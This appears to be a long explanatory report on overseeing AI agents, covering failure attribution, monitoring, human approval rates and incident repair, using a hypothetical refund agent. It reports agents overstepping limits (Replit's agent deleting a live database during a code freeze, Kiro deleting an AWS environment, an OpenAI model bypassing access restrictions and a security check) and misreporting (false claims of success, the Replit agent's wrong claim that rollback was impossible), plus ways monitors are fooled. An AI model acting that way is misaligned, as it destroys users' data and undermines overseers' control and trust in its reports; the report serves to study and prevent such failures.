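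Fuller records, like better models, make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failures with full traces. An automatic method found the faulty step in 30% of cases when it could search the whole trace and in 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. Letting it re-run the system from a suspected step raised the score to 33%. These tests gave the method the correct answer to the task, which a company investigating a live failure often won't have. Without the answer, the score on full traces fell from 30% to 26%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

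People don't always agree on which step caused a failure either. Suppose the retailer's agent takes the delivery date from the customer's message at step 3. A check at step 6 should compare the date with the carrier's record but lets it through, and the agent pays the refund at step 7. Step 3 is the cause by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because correcting it would have prevented the refund. Chen and colleagues would blame step 6, because the run could still recover until the check failed. The retailer should fix both steps, so a tool that identifies either one is useful.

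Some published scores are far higher than these, and a company shopping for a tool should be suspicious of them. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that finds the faulty step in 90.9% of failures in one benchmark, Who&When Pro, but 27.1% in another, TraceElephant. The failures in TraceElephant happened naturally, whereas Who&When Pro's makers planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This method labels the faulty step reliably, but it can also leave marks unrelated to the error.

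Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such marks. In one agent's runs in Who&When Pro, the written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. A second agent's runs had no such break, but a simple classifier that looked at each step without seeing the earlier ones still found 95.2% of the errors. On another benchmark, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3% overall. It did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors, but on the 55 natural failures it scored 20.0% against GPT-4.1's 54.5%.

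These marks probably don't account for the whole gap between RecordRoute's two scores. RecordRoute had 6,257 planted failures to learn from and only 218 natural ones. The natural runs were also longer, with about 27 steps to choose from instead of six. Still, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves Who&When Pro's single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and that doesn't mean the problem is close to solved for real agents.

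For now, the retailer can use attribution to decide where in a long trace to start reading. When the fault breaks a rule that code can test, the retailer doesn't need a model, since the trace already shows which payment went out without a confirmation. A tool trained on the retailer's own failures might do better, but someone would first have to label them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that most existing methods need either such labels or a lot of computation.

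### When behaviour changes slowly

Some problems are visible only across many runs. Suppose the supplier updates the model and the agent's typical goodwill credit rises from $15 to $28, nearly doubling what the retailer spends on credits. Each credit is still under the $30 limit and looks reasonable alone, so the gate allows it and no reviewer objects.

Reviewing a small sample of runs is a poor way to notice such a change. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, a reviewer of 300 runs should expect six failures instead of three. But the reviewer would have about an 8% chance of finding six or more even if the rate were still 1%. To detect the increase fairly reliably, the retailer would have to review about 2,300 runs from before the change and another 2,300 from after it.

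Numbers that code can calculate on every run are easier to track, such as the average credit, the share of requests refused, the number of tool calls and the share of cases handed to a person. None of these measures whether the agent is right, but the retailer can use a sudden shift to decide where to look. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which can help explain a shift. If the retailer keeps requesting the same model name but a different version starts answering on Tuesday, that change is a likely explanation for a shift on Wednesday.

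Customers change too. Refund requests go up after Christmas, whatever the agent does. To tell whether the agent or its customers have changed, the retailer can use the pre-release tests it repeats regularly. If the test results are unchanged but the live numbers have moved, the customers or their orders are the more likely cause.

Updating an agent can also make its monitor less accurate. Xu and Gao trained four judge models on the benchmark where the reasoning stopped at the error, and all of them scored at least 99.7%. The researchers then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. The trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of judges without this training fell by at most nine. A model update that makes an agent explain itself at every step could likewise cause a company's monitor to flag the wrong steps, even if the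 agent performed no worse. Monitors, like graders, therefore need retesting on runs with known answers whenever the agent changes.

### Privacy, storage and delay

Traces of refund conversations contain addresses and complaints, and show how long each supervisor took to approve a payment. Staff may reasonably wonder who is watching them. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that AWS held with 154 executives. At one hospital, a doctor assumed that an AI project meant the leadership was reading his messages. The leadership wasn't reading them, but staff took a year to trust the system. That project concerned emails, not agent traces, but a supervisor whose name is in every approval record could have the same worry.

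Organisations in those interviews looked at patterns across groups and removed identities from sensitive data before AI processed it. Removing identities entirely from agent traces would go too far, because the monitor could no longer check whether an order belonged to the customer. The retailer can instead replace each name with a consistent code and restrict who may look up the person behind it. Some people will still be identifiable from free text, so the retailer should delete conversations sooner than the records of payments and rule decisions.

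Another objection to monitoring is the storage it requires. Snowflake, which sells data storage and so benefits from the problem, notes that agent traces are longer and larger than those of ordinary applications, and that companies often keep only a sample. The number of faulty runs kept depends on when the software selects the sample. If it picks 10% of runs at random as they start, it keeps about 10 of the 100 faulty runs in the earlier example. If it waits until the monitor has checked each run, it can keep all 585 flagged runs and 10% of the others, which is about 15% of all runs and includes 91 of the 100 faulty ones. Dropping the model's inputs to save space is a worse option. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this cut the share of faulty steps found from 30% to 19%.

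A monitor that reads only finished runs is too late to stop a payment. Zhao and colleagues tested whether software could predict failure partway through a run, scoring predictions by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete run. On coding tasks the best averaged about 0.82, partly because failed runs there tended to be shorter. The methods relied mainly on a run's length and structure rather than the text of its messages, so a monitor that reads the conversation may do better. For refunds, the retailer has the simpler option of sending approved payments to the bank once an hour. The customer will hardly notice, and there is time for the monitor to flag a bad payment before the money leaves.

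## Human approval and review

People can check an agent's work before it acts, while it is working or after it has finished, and the later they check, the less they can prevent. Holding payments for an hour gives a person, as well as a monitor, time to step in.

### Before, during and after

For the refund agent, the three kinds of oversight look like this:

| | What the person sees | How long they have | What they can still prevent |
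|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One proposed payment, with whatever details the gate passes on | As long as the customer will wait | That payment |
| Supervision during a run | Messages and tool calls as they happen | Seconds, unless they pause the agent | Anything the agent hasn't done yet |
| Review afterwards | The whole trace and the result | Hours or days | The same mistake next time, and this payment only if the bank hasn't sent it |

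Products often combine these controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person, who can change the details before it runs. A supervisor at the retailer could then correct a $240 refund to $200 instead of refusing it.

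People can also approve a plan. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Some of their oversight came before the agent did anything, when they set controls and planned the work with the agent.

Companies that have deployed agents mostly keep people involved in running and evaluating them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said ten or fewer. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human judgement. The paper concludes that these teams depend "primarily" on people, but respondents could pick several methods, so the figure shows only that human judgement was the most common. Companies may have allowed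 agents more steps since the survey was done in 2025.

### What 2,000 approvals a day would take

Suppose the retailer required a supervisor to approve every refund, and the agent requested 2,000 refunds a day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, more than two people could do in eight-hour shifts. A supervisor can check an amount in 30 seconds but can't read a conversation. At six minutes each, the time allowed earlier for reading a run, the approvals would take 200 hours.

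The retailer can save most of that time by sending only some refunds to a person. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 are wrong, and only three of those are above $200:

| Refunds sent to a supervisor | Requests a day | Time at 30 seconds each | Wrong refunds no supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 16 h 40 min | 0 |
| Above $200 | 200 | 1 h 40 min | 17 |
| Above $200, except store credit | 140 | 1 h 10 min | 18 |
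| The same 140, plus unfamiliar refunds of any size | 240 | 2 h | 14 |

A threshold based on amount misses small errors, however often they happen. If the 17 small wrong refunds average $60, the retailer loses about $1,000 a day without a supervisor seeing any of them. The third row leaves out store credit because the retailer can cancel it until the customer spends it. "Unfamiliar" in the last row means a refund to a card the customer hasn't used before, or for a reason the agent has rarely handled. Checking these refunds finds four more errors, but only a review of finished runs would find a familiar error, such as misreading the same carrier's dates every day.

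Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would cut the review load much further for many other agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared to be irreversible. However, nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, and a language model classified each call from limited context.

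Another option is to use the software's confidence to choose which responses people review. In two cases Pan and colleagues studied, a judge model scored each response, experts checked the low-scoring ones, and the team sampled some of the high-scoring ones. This works only if the wrong responses get low scores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For each to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 2,000 refunds, that would be 784 reviews with the first system and 592 with the second.

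### What people do when an agent asks

The idea that people defer to machines is much older than AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which people supervise a machine that does the routine work and so lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later studies described automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information. Trust, workload and the machine's reliability affect its strength.

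Agents also make review harder because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, the second of two $120 refunds on one order looks harmless to a supervisor who sees only that request.

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from 93% in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because 97% of the prompts may well be for harmless commands that even a perfect reviewer would approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because they review plans more carefully, or only because they have more opinions about plans than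 about commands.

To test whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode, which has a model review commands instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%).

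A company could combine the two by having a person check whatever Auto Mode allows. In this experiment, the testers would have stopped six commands beyond the 937 that Auto Mode stopped.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with Auto Mode. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

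Auto Mode also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, Auto Mode identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The retailer's agent made a similar mistake with "I want my $240 back". Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

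*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that fatigue is the whole explanation and that asking less often would solve the problem. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked about every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

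| Group | Average number of prompts | Out-of-scope requests approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model asked about some | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Seven of the ten prompts in the second group were for out-of-scope actions, and people still approved almost half of them. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was waiting. Its approval rate may be high partly because participants who chose "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it. But the group also blocked fewer out-of-scope actions than the first group, even counting those that its rules stopped automatically.

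Approval depended more on what the agent proposed to do than on the number of prompts. In the first group, 20.6% let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, while 88.2% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many travellers would welcome that call, so not every approval was a mistake. The first group spent only about eight seconds on each action, well below the retailer's 30 seconds. However, a session of about 11 minutes can't show much about fatigue over a working day, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment.

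### Watching the agent instead

Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving each action. In Anthropic's February study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

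The figures don't measure whether users interrupted the right turns. Experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more corrections, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching would also be hard at the retailer, where one supervisor would have to follow dozens of conversations at once.

People are much better at noticing visible failures than silent ones. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code went through hidden checks. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes faulty code that visibly failed the checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident. Some who missed a fault had run generic checks that couldn't have exposed it, and some had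 found evidence of it but misread it.

### When there is twice as much to review

Review after the work is done depends on having enough reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

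The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Taking the growth in volume into account, reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

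The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise. The missing reviews may never have caught much, automated review may have caught the same faults, or more faults may have gone unnoticed because fewer people were reading the code. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company is also unusual in having an unlimited budget for AI tools.

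The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 1,278 code repositories from prominent AI developers and others, and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI to review code solves the problem of review volume.

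### Does routine approval make anyone accountable?

Supporters of routine approval argue that a named person who approves each payment has a reason to check it and can explain it later. Critics reply that approval mainly shifts blame to the supervisor for a decision the agent in effect made, without making the customer any safer. Some laws require human oversight, which gives companies a reason to keep an approval step whether or not it catches errors.

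Supporters of human approval can point to Yan's study, in which people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the out-of-scope ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone, although people in such systems can steer the work as well as approve it.

The 13.6% catch rate supports the critics, as does the finding that reviewers can't easily tell when they are failing. Yan's participants reported similar levels of control in all three groups, although the third group was less well protected. A supervisor may therefore believe they checked a payment when they only looked at it.

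Neither experiment tested the supporters' main claim, that people take more care when they have to answer for the result, because no participant would have faced consequences for a bad approval. A supervisor who has to answer for a $2,000 payment may well be more careful than a paid tester, but may also refuse valid refunds to be safe.

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, saying this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the evidence on routine prompts supports its position. The case for approval is much stronger for rare, expensive and irreversible actions, provided the supervisor has the facts, enough time and the authority to refuse. Blaming the missing confirmation on the supervisor who approved the $240 refund would have left the faulty gate in place.

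### Giving reviewers a fair chance

Many approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. One prompt asked for permission to run setup.py, a file that looks routine but can contain any code.

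The retailer's prompt should therefore show the total refunded on the order, the carrier's delivery date and the customer's own words. It should also show whether anyone can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests for such prompts. The gate should take these facts from the company's systems, not from the agent's summary. If a check has failed, the prompt should show the failure at the top, for example "Delivered 45 days ago. Limit: 30 days."

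Asking reviewers about fewer refunds is also worthwhile, but it won't make them reliable by itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and concludes that an approval step can become less safe if it asks too often, though this comes from modelling, not tests with people. Anthropic's catch rates allow a rough check. If five supervisors share all 2,000 refunds, each reviews 400, and at the 5% catch rate for tired reviewers they catch about one of the 20 wrong refunds. If they share only the selected 240, each reviews 48, and at the 17% rate for fresh reviewers they catch about one of the six wrong refunds in that group. Reviewing only the selected refunds takes about an eighth of the time, but about 19 wrong refunds go out either way.

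Those rates come from programmers looking at commands, and supervisors with better prompts may do far better. The retailer can test this with Anthropic's method, by adding a few invented bad refunds to the queue each week, setting the gate never to pay them, and counting how many the supervisors refuse. Their ordinary approval rate can't replace this test because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving. A year of approvals is therefore a poor reason to raise the $200 limit.

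## Correcting the system after a failure

If supervisors miss as many bad requests as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, some wrong refunds will reach the bank despite every earlier control. The retailer then has to limit the damage and fix whatever let them through.

### From the alarm to the repair

Suppose thieves with stolen passwords log in to customers' accounts and ask the agent to send refunds to "my new card". Each request satisfies all four of the retailer's rules because the login system has verified the account, the delivery is recent, the amount is under $200 and somebody presses the confirmation button. No rule specifies where the money should go. The agent approves 40 of these refunds over one weekend, and six of them are still waiting in the hourly batch when an alarm goes off.

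| Step | What the retailer does | Can it be automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spots a run of refunds to cards the customers have never used | Yes |
| Stop | Holds all refunds at the gate, while the agent goes on answering questions | Yes |
| Revoke access | Replaces the payment password and logs the thieves out | Yes |
| Restore | Cancels the six waiting refunds, asks the banks to return the other 34 and pays the real customers | Only the cancellations |
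| Find the cause | Reads the traces and sees that the agent took each card number from a message | Partly, since software can find the relevant traces |
| Change the system | Allows refunds only to the original card and sends exceptions to a person | No, because the policy's owner has to agree |
| Add to the tests | Turns the 40 conversations into test cases, along with valid refunds to customers whose cards have expired | Partly, since a person must decide the right answers |
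| Confirm | Runs the tests many times, then turns refunds back on for a tenth of customers | The tests, but not the decision to go back to full use |

Automation suits the early steps because a mistaken pause does little more than slow the retailer's refunds for an hour. Someone still has to choose the trigger in advance, balancing missed faults against false alarms, as with any alarm. If a pause could do more harm than the fault, as with the agent that freezes stolen bank cards, the alarm should call a person instead.

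Stopping the agent doesn't remove its access. A second copy or a scheduled job may still have the payment password, so the retailer has to replace the password as well.

Before restoring anything, the retailer should copy the traces somewhere the restore can't affect. Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent. According to its documentation, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint also resets the agent's memory. This makes it easier to continue the work, but it could remove evidence of what went wrong.

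The retailer can make the change in several places. Telling the agent to use the original card is quickest, but a rule in the gate is more dependable. A payment system that rejects any other card is better still, because it works even if the gate fails. Replacing or retraining the model is usually the worst first choice for a fault like this one, because it can change how the agent handles everything else, so the retailer would have to repeat all its tests.

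Live results can help confirm the repair. If the retailer handled 4,000 refunds that weekend, 1% of them went to thieves. At 2,000 refunds a day, a tenth of customers would produce 400 refunds in two days. If the repair had done nothing and the thieves kept trying at the same rate, the chance of seeing no thefts in 400 refunds would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. But the thieves may have given up when the refunds stopped, so the retailer also needs to check the replayed conversations.

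### What makes an action reversible

To reverse an agent's action, a company needs a copy of the earlier state and someone who can restore it without the agent's help. It also has to notice the mistake before the copy expires. By default, Replit lets users return a live database to any second in the past seven days, but they can shorten that window to six hours or turn the feature off. If an agent deletes records on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday, the company can still recover them under the default setting, but with a six-hour window it would need a separate backup.

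Restoring a database can also destroy good data. Suppose an agent deletes 500 customer records at 10:00 and staff notice at 16:00. Returning the whole database to 9:59 brings back the records but removes six hours of new orders. Replit warns that after a restore, users can go back to an earlier point but not forward to a later one. It is safer to restore the old data into a separate copy and transfer only the missing records to the live database.

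An app's code and its live data also have separate histories. Restoring only one could leave new code running on old data, which may cause a second failure.

Nobody can reverse an action once outsiders have relied on it. The retailer can ask a bank to return $150, but the thief may have spent it. A delay makes more actions reversible, which is why the hourly batch saved six refunds. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes a similar seven-day delay between a user removing a live database and Replit permanently deleting it.

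### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software companies. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

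The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no control enforced it. According to SaaStr's account, enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". The agent could write to the live database because the app used a single database for both development and real data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself, according to Tom's Hardware. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't roll it back. He tried the rollback anyway and got the data back, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's recovery documentation, so it had little basis for its answer.

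When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage 95 out of 100. A model can produce such an explanation whether or not it is true. The agent's permissions were far more useful for finding the cause, because they showed that it could change live data at any time, even during a freeze.

The Stack was sceptical of the uproar, noting that Lemkin hadn't published all his prompts, that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built project, and that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to roll back. Without the full prompts, the exact wording of the freeze is known only from Lemkin's account. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible".

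Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the feature was soon in beta. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and added a planning mode in which the agent cannot change code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

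Replit's agent can now read the live database but not change it directly. It can still delete a column from the development database, and publishing the app then makes the same change to the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. This is much safer than before, but the last protection against losing live data this way is the user's review of the warning.

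Separating the databases also made recovery more complicated. The 2025 rollback probably worked because development and live data shared one database. Today's checkpoint rollback never touches live data, so a user has to know about the separate restore function to recover it.

### Kiro and the AWS disruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the previous December. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. The interruption affected a system that lets customers see what they are spending on AWS. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

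Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It confirmed a disruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. Amazon called the interruption brief without giving its length, and didn't dispute that Kiro deleted the environment.

The two accounts differ more sharply over a second incident. In its reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But the Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the second had no impact on a customer-facing AWS service. A second incident evidently did occur, and the dispute is over whether it counts as an AWS disruption.

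Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times reports what the engineers told Kiro to do. Three controls could have prevented the December deletion. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, a second person normally approves such changes, and the engineer's role should have limited what anyone using that role could do. Amazon says the role was broader than expected. The Financial Times' sources say AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that no second person had to approve the changes.

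Neither account explains how anyone noticed the failure. Afterwards, AWS required peer review for access to live systems, gave staff more training, and added other safeguards it hasn't described.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or with a person typing commands. That is true of the access problem, and is a good reason to fix the role first. But under Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive step, the agent's choice was also a cause, because a different choice would have avoided the outage. Even someone who blames the agent should start with its permissions, because a company can limit a role far more reliably than it can predict what an agent will choose.

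Giving agents fewer permissions than the engineers who use them would limit the damage when a reviewer misses something, but neither safeguard that Amazon named does this.

### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI found its problem during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which said to publish them. To do this, it got around a restriction on outside access. In another task, it got past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own.

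OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credits monitoring and the small number of users with revealing these problems. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own work, so stopping the model could not make the results private again.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions rather than each action alone. It can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This divides the work sensibly between software and people, though users may approve out of habit, as they may with any other approval request.

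OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and on 20 July reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI is unusually open about the failures, but it assessed their severity itself and gives no numbers for the repair. It also notes that a replayed model doesn't always attempt the same action again, so a clean replay may be luck. OpenAI made the first safeguards deliberately strict and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. After each change, it would need to run the replay again to know whether the monitor still catches what it caught before.

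### Why repairs fail

A repair can be too narrow. If the retailer blocks refunds whenever a customer writes "new card", the next thief can write "my wife's card". Replit's separate databases fixed the general problem, but some older apps that users had copied from others stayed connected to shared databases until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly 11 months after Lemkin lost his data.

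Tests can fit the last failure too closely. The retailer's engineers might adjust the agent's instructions until none of the 40 stolen refunds goes through, and end up with an agent that recognises those conversations but not the next attempt. Someone else should therefore write variations, including some legitimate requests, that the engineers don't see until they have finished the repair. OpenAI says that doing better on tests drawn from its incidents also made the model safer in real use, though it doesn't say by how much. This suggests that such tests can be useful beyond the original cases.

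Changing the monitor and the agent together makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose the agent produces 100 faulty runs a week and the monitor catches 90. After an update to both, the monitor catches 45. The agent may now make half as many mistakes, or the monitor may now miss more than half of them. The retailer can find out by testing the new monitor on old runs with known faults before it changes the agent. OpenAI changed the model's training, the monitor and the user's controls before restoring access, so outsiders can't tell which change accounts for the quiet weeks that followed.

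Sometimes nobody is responsible for the repair. At the retailer, one team writes the refund policy, another maintains the gate and an outside company supplies the model. Each can reasonably blame the others, since the policy didn't specify where refunds should go, the gate didn't check the destination and the model accepted a stranger's card. The retailer should name one person who can require changes from all three and who closes the case only after seeing the test results.

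Arguments about blame can get in the way of correcting the system. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week (Fortune, 2026). Internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss the incidents, according to a later Fortune article (2026). Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. It blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far.

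Amazon may be right, and the retail site is separate from AWS, so these incidents don't show that the December repair failed. But engineers usually look for repairs among the causes listed, so it would be better to list the agent's role as disputed than to delete it.

### Rewarding work that looks right

The retailer could also try to improve its agent continuously by keeping whichever version gets the best results. This works badly if the results come from the agent's own reports. Advani found hundreds of failed runs in which agents claimed success, and a retailer that selects for such claims will get more of them. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because a version that writes "your refund is on its way" more often scores higher.

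Customer ratings seem more independent, but customers usually give them before they can check their bank accounts. Compare two invented versions of the agent. Suppose 90% of customers who believe their refund worked give a good rating, compared with 20% of those who learn that it failed:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds handled correctly | 90% | 85% |
| What customers hear when a refund fails | That it failed | That it worked |
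| Good ratings | 83% | 90% |

Version A gets good ratings from 83% of customers: 81% after correct refunds (0.9 × 0.9) and 2% after failures it reports (0.1 × 0.2). Version B gets good ratings from 90%, because all of its customers believe their refund worked. A retailer that went by ratings would therefore choose Version B, even though it fails more often and hides its failures.

Selecting for high customer ratings also rewards breaking the rules. A customer who gets a refund 45 days after delivery will probably be happier than one who gets a polite refusal, so this selection gradually weakens the 30-day limit. If the limit is in code, a gate would still stop the payment, but nothing similar protects the clauses that depend on the agent's judgement.

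The retailer should therefore choose between versions by checking the ledger a week later and checking whether each refund followed the policy. Ratings still help decide which conversations to read, because an angry customer may have found a fault that no rule covers.

### How often companies withdraw an agent

Sinch, which sells communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies in ten countries in January and February 2026. It reported that 74% of companies had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent because of a governance failure, a broad term that covers leaked data and false statements to customers. Among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature, the figure was 81%.

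Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) explains that the 74% applies only to companies that had put an agent into use, which were 62% of those surveyed. The headline of the press release, Sinch (2026), omits this qualification. The 74% is equivalent to about 46% of the whole sample, which is still a large share.

In the same press release, Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, interprets the 81% in two ways. He says companies with mature governance "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". He also says governance doesn't solve the problem, since otherwise "the most mature teams would roll back less, not more". Sinch then argues that companies need better communications infrastructure, which it sells.

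Better detection could easily explain the difference. Suppose 90% of companies in both groups had a failure serious enough to justify a rollback. If the mature group noticed 90% of these failures and companies overall noticed 82%, the survey would show rollback rates of 81% and 74%. But it could show the same rates if both groups noticed failures equally well and the mature group had more of them. Sinch calls better monitoring the most likely explanation, but a survey that counts only rollbacks can't show how many failures went unnoticed.

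There may also be more mundane explanations. The survey asked whether the company had *ever* withdrawn an agent, so, as in VentureBeat's survey, companies with more agents had more chances to have done so. Some companies may also have built their guardrails because of an earlier rollback. And the companies rated their own maturity. Of those that felt confident about their readiness to use agents, 75% had experienced a rollback, almost the same as the overall figure, so these self-assessments don't seem very informative.

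Even on the favourable reading, mature guardrails let many failures reach customers. A company that has invested heavily in prevention therefore still needs a tested way to withdraw an agent. A rollback may mean that someone stopped a fault early, so it isn't necessarily a bad sign.

Sinch reports that 16% of companies withdrew an agent mainly because of "lack of auditability", which it describes as being unable to diagnose what went wrong. That percentage includes companies that had never withdrawn an agent, and among those that had, the share is more than a fifth. Companies that couldn't diagnose the failure could switch the agent off, but without a usable trace they had no sound way to choose a repair or test whether it had worked.

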